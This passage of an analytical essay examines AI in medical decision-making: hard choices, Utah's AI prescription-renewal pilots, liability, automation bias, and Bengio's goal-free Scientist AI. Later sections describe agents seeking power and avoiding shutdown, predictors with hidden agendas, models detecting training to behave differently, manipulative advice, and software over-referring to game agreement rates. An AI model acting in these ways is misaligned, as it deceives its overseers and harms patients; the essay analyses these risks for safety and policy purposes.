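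No single set of utilities can represent his view. If neither surgery nor monitoring has the higher utility, their utilities must be equal. The improved surgery has a higher utility than the original, so it must also have a higher utility than monitoring, which contradicts his preference.

One objection is that one option is better and the man just doesn't know which. A day less in hospital wouldn't remove that uncertainty, so he would still hesitate. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, acknowledges this view but notes that most philosophers working on the subject reject it. Wang's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Even if the student could have predicted exactly what each choice would achieve, it seems he could still have found neither better. That is plausible, but it rests on an intuition that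 a critic need not share.

Wang argues that AI agents designed to optimise have two problems with such choices. First, they can't recognise them. An agent that maximises a weighted sum assumes that every pair of options is ranked or equal. Another method lists all the options that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. But two options on this list can be equal, hard to choose between, or have an obvious winner. For example, a plan that saves ten lives and a plan that saves a litre of fuel would both be on the list if neither did any good on the other measure.

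The second problem is that even an agent that recognised a hard choice could not settle it as people sometimes do, by deliberating until they prefer one option, without learning any new facts. Wang thinks a machine would need to change its own objectives to do this.

The claim about recognition is right about an optimiser with one set of weights, but software could keep several sets. The medic's first two choices fitted any weight between 0.4 and 0.67, and neither (5, 3) nor (3, 5) wins across that whole range. An improved first option, (5.2, 3), beats (5, 3) at every weight in the range, but (3, 5) still beats both at 0.45. The software would therefore show the same pattern as the man who was offered better surgery, and it could flag the choice as unsettled. Wang also considers an ensemble solution. But the software couldn't use this pattern to distinguish a medic with no settled preference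 from one whose choices it hadn't observed enough.

Wang points out that language models are a separate case because they can discuss several objectives and describe a choice as hard. But their decisions may not reflect this. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, models often acknowledged values on both sides. Yet in 82% of cases, the typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and its answers did not vary more when doctors were more divided. This suggests a mismatch between what the models say and how they decide, but it is not conclusive, since doctors can disagree about a case that each of them finds easy.

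### What a machine could do with a hard choice

The simplest response is to ask a person. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donor livers, eliminated those that were worse on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. This works when the decision can wait, but Smith and colleagues argue that some emergencies need a decision within seconds, and Wang considers human oversight insufficient in many settings. People could still make some of these choices in advance by settling on a rule, as the policymakers did.

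A second possibility is to choose at random. If two casualties have equally strong claims and only one can have the last unit of blood, a coin toss at least gives each the same chance. Wang thinks an arbitrary choice is fine between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona but seems wrong for Sartre's student. Repeated random choices can also go wrong. A machine could switch from the improved surgery to monitoring, since it ranks neither higher, and then from monitoring to the original surgery for the same reason. It would end up with an option it ranks below the one it started with. To prevent this, it would have to remember what it had already turned down.

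Chang thinks a person can commit to one option and so gain a reason to choose it that they didn't have before. The man with prostate cancer might decide to be someone who lives with uncertainty and keeps his body intact, and choose monitoring on that basis. A machine could imitate this by recording its first choice and treating later cases the same way, which would at least make it consistent. But unlike the man, it would be committing someone else to live with the choice. Wang concludes that giving AI the autonomy to revise its objectives involves trade-offs that are themselves hard to assess.

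### Whose priorities should count

In the Moment mostly copies the priorities of medical staff. The practical justification is that medics already make these choices on the battlefield, and software that copies a trusted medic might do no worse. But the studies measured only whether medics trusted the software, not whether casualties would have trusted it. A wounded soldier from another unit has good reason to object to a profile that favours the medic's own unit. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another.

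Patients have the strongest claim to have their priorities followed when a choice affects only them, such as whether to accept a risky operation that might save a leg. McVay and colleagues suggest their method could eventually let software represent a patient's own treatment priorities. But patients' priorities can't settle who gets treated first, because most people would choose themselves or their children.

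For choices between patients, the public has a better claim to set the priorities than the medic or any one patient, because anyone might need the last bed. A public rule can also apply equally to everyone, and people can challenge it before it is used. But the rule needn't be the same everywhere. Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public insurer may reasonably want different balances between missed emergencies and unnecessary visits.

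The choice of whose priorities to follow matters more with software because software can apply one person's priorities so widely. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used, no more than 70% of the doctors supported either option. Patients may therefore get different advice from different doctors, whereas a single model used in every hospital would give nearly everyone the same answer. Copying one medic's profile into every field hospital would have a similar effect, and the medic would never have seen most of the patients. The obvious person to hold responsible for the result would be whoever chose that profile.

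## AI prescribing in Utah and the legal line between advice and decision

Utah officials have agreed to let software issue real prescriptions, whereas the medics in DARPA's studies only had to imagine handing patients over to software. Doctronic's system renews drugs that a doctor has already prescribed, and Nolla Health's issues first prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, a doctor approves every prescription at first, later checks prescriptions after they have gone out, and eventually checks only a sample. Reducing the doctor's role in this way would turn a decision support system into an autonomous one without any change to the software.

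Normally only licensed professionals can prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive such a rule for one company if the agency that regulates the profession also agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose of a waiver is to gather evidence about whether the rule should change. A waiver initially lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it.

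### How Doctronic handles a request

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out the steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name on it matches.
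3. The software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

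A renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by video, and they can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong.

The software must also refer a case if the information conflicts, if the patient may be having a problem with the drug, or if the case's complexity "exceeds predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement gives no figures for these thresholds, but they reflect how bad an unsuitable renewal is compared with an unnecessary appointment. If an unsuitable renewal is 19 times as bad, the same algebra as for the treatment threshold means the software should refer any case with more than a 5% chance of being unsuitable. If it is only four times as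 bad, the threshold rises to 20%. A patient with a doctor nearby may prefer the 5% threshold, while someone who would run out of tablets two months before the next available appointment may prefer 20%.

### The drug list

Doctronic can renew only the drugs on a published list of about 190, many of them for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctronic also removed several riskier drugs before the launch, on the recommendation of doctors and pharmacists who advised the state. Keeping a drug on the list means judging that easier renewal is worth the risk of missing a problem.

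The chat and the pharmacy record can leave out a good deal. Surescripts records what a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably include test results, blood pressure, hospital discharge notes or new diagnoses, and the patient may not mention them. Suppose a woman has taken metformin for diabetes for six years and her kidneys have begun to fail without symptoms. She collects her tablets on time, feels well and answers every question honestly. A blood test from last month would show that her dose needs review, but neither the chat nor the pharmacy record would.

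The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record, or else provide a free video appointment, before renewing a prescription. It decided against this in the memo, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and record why any decline. It also pointed out that other prescribers often work with incomplete records. For example, Utah already lets pharmacists dispense a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. But it acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that missing history matters most in long-term illness.

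Another of its reasons was that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo. Metformin is on the list, and the memo lists kidney tests as relevant to it. The office also proposed requiring recent laboratory results before Doctronic renews three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These rules would make sense only if the list included drugs for which test results matter.

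The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

Refusing to renew a drug can also harm patients. The office cites an estimate that links patients' failure to take their medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure includes people who stop because of side effects or price, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

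### Nolla Health and the three stages of review

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026. Patients answer a questionnaire and photograph their face, and the software scores their acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It can choose among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay (2026). Unlike Doctronic's system, it must diagnose the patient and select a treatment that no doctor has previously chosen for them.

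Nolla's agreement with the state contains "hard stops", conditions under which the software must block the prescription or refer the patient. They cover anyone under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, severe acne and known reasons not to use a drug. They work like the arguments that eliminate a diagnosis in Fox and Krause's system, because no factor in favour of prescribing can outweigh them.

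Review shrinks in three stages in both pilots:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients in the original plan, now the first 250 renewals in each drug group | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a sample each month | 5–10% | At least 10% |

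Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that two doctors review each Nolla prescription in the first stage. The change to Doctronic's first stage closed a gap in the original plan, under which 250 problem-free renewals of blood pressure tablets could have ended prior review for blood thinners as well.

Doctronic and Nolla must do more than reach a set number of patients to move to the next stage. Doctronic needs the office's approval. Its agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The state requires Nolla to reach at least 95% agreement with no missed hard stops. Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions under the programme, must exceed 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

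The required rate is another value weight, since it sets how many disputed prescriptions the state will accept in return for less work for doctors. A lower rate for acne cream is reasonable, because its most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The lack of a published minimum for Doctronic is harder to justify, because its list includes drugs that can cause serious bleeding.

The numbers of patients are also small for testing the system. A system that doctors agreed with 91% of the time in the long run would still have about a one in ten chance of reaching 95% agreement or more on 100 cases. Rare dangers are even harder to detect. If one renewal in 100 were dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous renewals in 250 would be about 8%. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, that chance would be about 78%, so a first stage with no dangerous renewals would be likely whether or not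 the danger existed.

Sampling makes rare errors slower to find. With a 5% sample, doctors would find a one-in-1,000 error about once every 20,000 renewals. Complaints and reports from pharmacists might reveal it sooner. In Nolla's pilot, a severe adverse event returns every prescription to prior review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours.

### Whether any prescription has gone out unreviewed

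Early accounts made Doctronic sound more independent than it was. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) said the pilot allowed "an autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) agent" to renew prescriptions, though it added that doctors would check the output at first. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that doctors still reviewed every order and that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop", although the AI was doing all the work (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

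By October, the state's FAQ listed the new conditions for leaving the first stage but named no drug group that had met them. Nolla had only just started, and in November HealthDay still described Nolla's later stages as plans. There is therefore no public evidence that either company's software has issued a prescription without a doctor's prior approval. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the company needed a new decision from the office to continue.

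### What agreement with doctors measures

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the software referred the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory work. According to a summary quoted by Human Progress, doctors considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

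For every 1,000 requests, these percentages come to:

| | Doctors would renew | Doctors would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software referred the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The software's decisions matched the doctors' in 848 of the 1,000 cases. Approving every request would have matched them in 742, so the questions and checks appear to separate suitable renewals from unsuitable ones. But without prior review, the 65 disputed renewals would have gone to a pharmacy. Some may have been harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that Doctronic analysed an earlier set of cases in which its software and doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

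The result also depends on how one counts agreement. Human Progress quotes 97% for cases in which at least one of two doctors agreed with a recommended renewal. If the 91% is an average over the same pairs of doctors, then both agreed in 85% of cases, only one did in 12%, and neither did in 3%. Doctronic would exceed Nolla's 95% requirement if one doctor's agreement were enough, but would fall well below it if both had to agree. It would fall short of Legion's 98% under either count.

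A high rate shows that the software mostly does what these doctors would have done with the same information. If they see only the chat and the pharmacy record, they will approve the metformin for the woman with failing kidneys, and her case will count as a success. They would need a blood test or a record of what happened to her later to find the mistake. About three months into the pilot, the office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures for later stages.

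Agreement can also rise without the software improving. If a company counts only recommended renewals, it can raise its score by referring every doubtful case. Referred patients then wait longer, and doctors get back some of the work the pilot was supposed to save them. Tracking the rate of overcautious referrals as well makes this harder to hide.

The reviewers in the first results were Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office concluded that the safeguards greatly limited the likely harm to ordinary users.

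Doctronic's application cited a different kind of agreement, from its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits. Its AI gave the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a compatible treatment plan in 99.2%. As with MYCIN, treatment plans could be compatible even when the leading diagnoses differed. But most of those patients presumably had a new complaint. Deciding whether a drug still suits someone after six years depends more on what has changed since it was first prescribed.

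### The medical board's objections

Utah's medical licensing board learned about Doctronic's pilot only after it had started. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen backed the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), an internal medicine association, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

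The state refused the next day. Two officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks about the things the board listed, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that the message had been "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it".

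The officials' reply addresses the concern about patients in the first stage, but the board also objected to what comes after it. The two sides also disagree about what an ordinary refill involves. The board described a careful reassessment, while the office's memo describes queues of requests that a covering doctor often approves with little individual review. If the memo is right, eight lines of questioning by an AI may be more thorough than what many patients get now. But doctors who approve ordinary refills with little review may approve the AI's recommendations the same way. That would weaken the state's main reason for not suspending the pilot, which was that doctors review the recommendations first.

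Another gap is that the doctor who first prescribed the drug may never find out about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves patients to tell their doctors, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where other clinicians can look it up. He said the company was filling gaps in care when the existing system was slow, without replacing the patient's relationship with a doctor.

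The state changed its process for later pilots. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office. HealthDay reports that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine on its own. He said AI would have to meet the same very high standards as people, and he doubted that it could.

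### Who is liable

Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, including those no doctor reads before they go out. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing division won't act against the company for unlicensed practice if the company follows the agreed terms. The division also won't enforce certain conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient.

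This protection covers discipline by the division but not lawsuits, so a patient who bled after an unsuitable renewal of a blood thinner could seek damages from Doctronic and perhaps from the named doctor. Doctronic must also cover any losses that the state agencies suffer because of the pilot. The state now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

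The signed agreement suspends enforcement of some licensing standards for the doctor whose name is on the order. In its public answers, however, the state describes the licensing standards for clinicians as untouched and promises "an accountable practitioner behind every order." The doctor would be accountable in court for a decision they didn't make, but partly shielded from the body that licenses them.

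Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The state now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

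Doctronic describes its role in conflicting ways. Its executives told the Associated Press that they regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate, but its website describes it as an "AI doctor" that "does not practice medicine". The first description helps the company avoid federal device regulation, and the second could help it in a malpractice case.

### When a score counts as a decision

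European courts have already had to decide whether a company that only supplies a score is making a decision, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

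The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, in case C-634/21. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. According to the German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

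The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the woman could have asked it to explain that decision, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had weighed the factors. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that holds the value weights.

The ruling doesn't ban such scores, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong.

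The court's reasoning is a useful test of the pilot's first stage, even though the GDPR doesn't apply in Utah. Under that reasoning, who made the decision would depend on how heavily the doctor relied on the AI's recommendation, even if the doctor signed the order. The 91% agreement rate can't establish this, because two careful doctors working independently might also agree that often.

### When a clinician can check the reasoning

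US law approaches the question through the software's design. Since 2016, some decision support software has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device, which keeps it free of device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
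- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions, including that the basis for the recommendation can be reviewed.

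Doctronic's system fits this exemption poorly. It deals directly with patients, and in the later stages no professional would see most recommendations before they took effect. Nolla's system also analyses photographs of the skin to assess a disease. The FDA could usually regulate a product outside the exemption as a device, though falling outside it wouldn't make either product illegal. Doctronic's executives declined to tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

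The two tests can produce opposite results for the same software. Suppose a program displays its reasons and sources clearly, but a tired doctor approves all 80 of its recommendations in ten minutes. The program could meet the American condition because the doctor was able to check its reasoning. Under the European test, however, the program may have made the decisions because the doctor relied on it so heavily. If another program gives only an unexplained score, and the doctor treats it as one minor consideration among many, the program would fail the American condition, but the doctor would still have made the decision under the European test.

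A regulator can apply the American test before anyone uses the software, which is a practical advantage. The European test is closer to what matters to the patient, but applying it requires evidence of how people respond to the advice.

### How often people follow automated advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale for suspected cancer. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

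These radiologists had the image in front of them and could have ignored the suggestion, but being able to check the advice didn't ensure that they checked it well. The experiment was small, and reading an X-ray is different from renewing a prescription. *Automation bias*, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, covered a wider range of tasks and estimated that wrong advice from decision support systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This effect is much smaller, but it would still matter across thousands of renewals.

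If Doctronic's reviewers behave like the radiologists, some of the 91% agreement comes from seeing the recommendation. While doctors are still approving every renewal, the state could measure this effect by hiding the recommendation in some cases and checking whether they reach the same answer. It could also insert invented requests with an unsuitable recommendation, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient who reports black stools, and count how many the doctors catch. If they approved most of these, the software would already be making many of the decisions, and patients in the first stage would have less protection than the state told the medical board they had.

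## The proposal to keep AI as an adviser

Utah's pilot programs reduce the doctor's role in stages. In contrast, Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should never hand important decisions to computers, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that a programmer can ultimately write down, from choosing, which depends on judgement and includes things nobody can calculate, such as emotions.

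According to the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a lecture on Weizenbaum's book, he attacked certain uses of AI but didn't claim that AI was impossible. He also attacked the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as one about means. In one of his stories, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam thought moral objections wouldn't be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

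Weizenbaum's argument is weakest where it moves from how people choose to who must choose. Suppose compassion does improve a judge's sentences. Something must then serve the same purpose if a machine replaces the judge, but a person can sometimes provide it in advance. Doctors do this when they set a defibrillator's cut-off, so the device needs no compassion of its own. Weizenbaum could answer that nobody can foresee every case that calls for mercy. That is a good reason to keep a human judge, but a poor objection to the defibrillator.

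The landmine story also suggests that having a human present doesn't ensure that anyone makes a choice in Weizenbaum's sense. The scientists had ordinary emotions but still calculated instead of choosing. A doctor who approves a program's recommendations without reading them isn't choosing either.

His position is stronger without the claim about what computers lack. A defendant may deserve to be sentenced by someone who understands what prison is like, even if a program would sentence more consistently, and no record of good performance by the program could refute that. But this argument applies to far fewer decisions than all the "important" ones, and it doesn't justify making a person approve each shock to a failing heart.

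### An AI with no preferences

The essay *Caring Machines* predicted that a machine that could think but not want would lie idle. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, hopes to build something close to such a machine. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. They worry that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off, and that developers don't yet know how to set an agent's goals reliably.

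The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. According to the proposal, an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and would only report probabilities.

Bengio and his team define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. They argue that a program that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one that artificially puts twice as much weight on one category does. By this definition, a scan reader trained to treat a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm would be goal-directed, and so would an insulin controller that penalises low blood sugar more than high. The team is, in effect, trying to keep value weights out of the part of the system that makes predictions.

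Scientist AI has two main parts. The world model proposes theories about causes and effects, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. The inference machine answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose one theory, with a probability of 70%, implies that a drug will harm 1% of patients like this one, and a rival theory, with a probability of 30%, implies that it will harm 20%. The inference machine should report

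0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

A system that committed itself to the likelier theory would report 1% and miss most of the risk.

The training data also need special treatment, because most human writing expresses somebody's aims. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, argues that today's assistants learn to please people, and so learn to "care" about the effects of their answers. Scientist AI would instead store "someone wrote X" separately from "X is true". If a thousand websites claim that a vitamin cures cancer, the world model has to explain why they claim it. One possible explanation is that the vitamin works, and another is that its makers are good at marketing.

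A theory that fits the data could still contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so an agenda that takes ten bits to describe would make the theory 1,024 times less probable. They also want the system to start afresh with each question, so that it can't remember a plan from one question to the next. They say the threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

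### How much risk is too much

The same system could check the actions of another AI. This "guardrail" would work in three steps:

1. It lists the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. It blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent proposes surgery for the 62-year-old man with prostate cancer, and the guardrail blocks any treatment with more than a 10% chance of "lasting harm". In the ProtecT trial, 24% of the surgery group wore pads for leakage at year 12. The operation therefore exceeds the limit if leakage counts as lasting harm, but not if only death from the cancer counts, for which the figure is 2.2%. Because the guardrail has to satisfy every plausible interpretation, it would block an operation that the man may want. With a threshold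 of 30%, it would allow the operation under either of these interpretations.

A better predictor could improve the 24% estimate but couldn't determine whether the limit should be 10% or 30%. The right limit, like the treatment threshold, depends on the benefit as well as the harm. A guardrail based only on harm would apply the same limit to a cancer operation and a facelift. Bengio and colleagues write that the guardrail would apply "our risk tolerances", which leaves open whose tolerances those are.

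A later paper is more explicit about this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the definition of harm a "normative decision" that people should make. The limit on the system's total risk is also for people to set. Their guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer:

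increase in risk = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

where p₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ the probability without it. The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold, α.

Even the form of this comparison involves a value judgement. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 scores 0.69, so the system withholds it, although it would add only one harm per thousand cases. An answer that raises the probability from 50% to 60% scores 0.41, so the system releases it, although it would add 100 harms per thousand cases. Measuring risk by proportion makes sense for very unlikely catastrophes, but it would be a poor fit for an intensive care unit, where serious risks are common.

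The formula also treats silence as the safe option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Such settings are common in medicine. For example, a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets is at risk because nobody has acted.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. Its main published result by late 2026 is the mathematical argument in the paper on honest prediction, which concerns the danger that training accidentally produces a predictor with harmful aims. The central theorem is

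probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If untrained, random predictors are sorted into groups by how large their errors are, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those figures are only illustrative, but the paper gives two reasons to expect small values. Serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, which random errors are unlikely to produce, and training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. These reasons are plausible, but the theorem's value depends on whether they hold. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor. The paper sets requirements for the step that separates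 claims from facts, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed papers on the Scientist AI design and an experiment on existing language models, but no completed system. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence and then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from three families could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to detect that it is in training, which would matter if it then behaved differently. The experiment doesn't test the Scientist AI design. In July, LawZero (2026) also announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the Scientist AI's core components.

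The first product may be more modest than the full design. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. The 2025 proposal suggested adapting an ordinary language model for this. That would be much quicker, but an ordinary model has already learned to imitate people, which the full design is supposed to avoid.

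### Whether advice is useful enough

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an AI limited to advice will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than one that acts. If a person has to approve and carry out every step, the system can work only as fast as that person. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies are building agents because users want them.

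The medical cases support part of this argument. A defibrillator that only gave advice would be useless to someone who had just collapsed. Software that can only advise a doctor does little for the many adults in Utah who have no primary care provider.

Bengio replies in TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* that people don't need agents to get the benefits of AI. He says a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth it if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions. The 2025 proposal cites protein structure prediction as a scientific advance made without an agent.

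This answer is good on science but weaker on competition, because a company that sells only advice may still lose its customers to one that sells agents. Bengio and colleagues recognise this pressure and think only global coordination can remove it. They designed the guardrail partly because they expect others to build agents anyway, and they would let it supervise narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The proposal is less absolute than Weizenbaum's because it would let some machines act, though the most capable predictor wouldn't have goals of its own.

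An adviser could also turn into an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a very capable AI for the best plan, the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. The Scientist AI proposal concedes that the conversion would be easy. A short program could repeatedly ask the AI what an agent would do next, carry out the answer and report the result. A guardrail might block some of these questions, but the proposal accepts that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

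### How advice changes the outcome

An adviser can affect the world through the people who listen to it. One contributor to a forum discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, imagines an AI whose aim is to get rid of a patient's disease. The AI predicts that the patient will kill himself if he hears that he will soon die in agony, so it tells him that, because his death would get rid of the disease. The reply in the thread is that a proper tool works out its answer separately from how to present it, so it wouldn't choose words for their effect. Scientist AI goes further, since its training would never reward an answer for its effect.

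An AI adviser's forecasts can change what happens even if the system has no aims, and so no reason to manipulate anyone. Suppose doctors give intensive care to patients with a good chance of survival and comfort care to the rest. One patient has a 60% chance of surviving with intensive care and a 10% chance without it. If the AI forecasts 60%, the doctors give him intensive care and the forecast is right. If it forecasts 10%, they give him comfort care and that forecast is right too, so the AI can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone.

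One remedy in the 2025 proposal is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If the doctors would otherwise treat half of such patients intensively, the answer is 35%. That figure is correct for a hospital that doesn't have the forecast, but a doctor who reads it and withholds intensive treatment reduces the patient's chance to 10%. A second copy of the system could check whether releasing the figure would do harm. In the 2026 version, separate code selects among self-fulfilling forecasts by a rule that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted harm. That rule would select 60% here, which seems right, but ranking outcomes by harm depends on someone's values. In this case it would be simpler to report both figures, 60% with intensive treatment and 10% without it.

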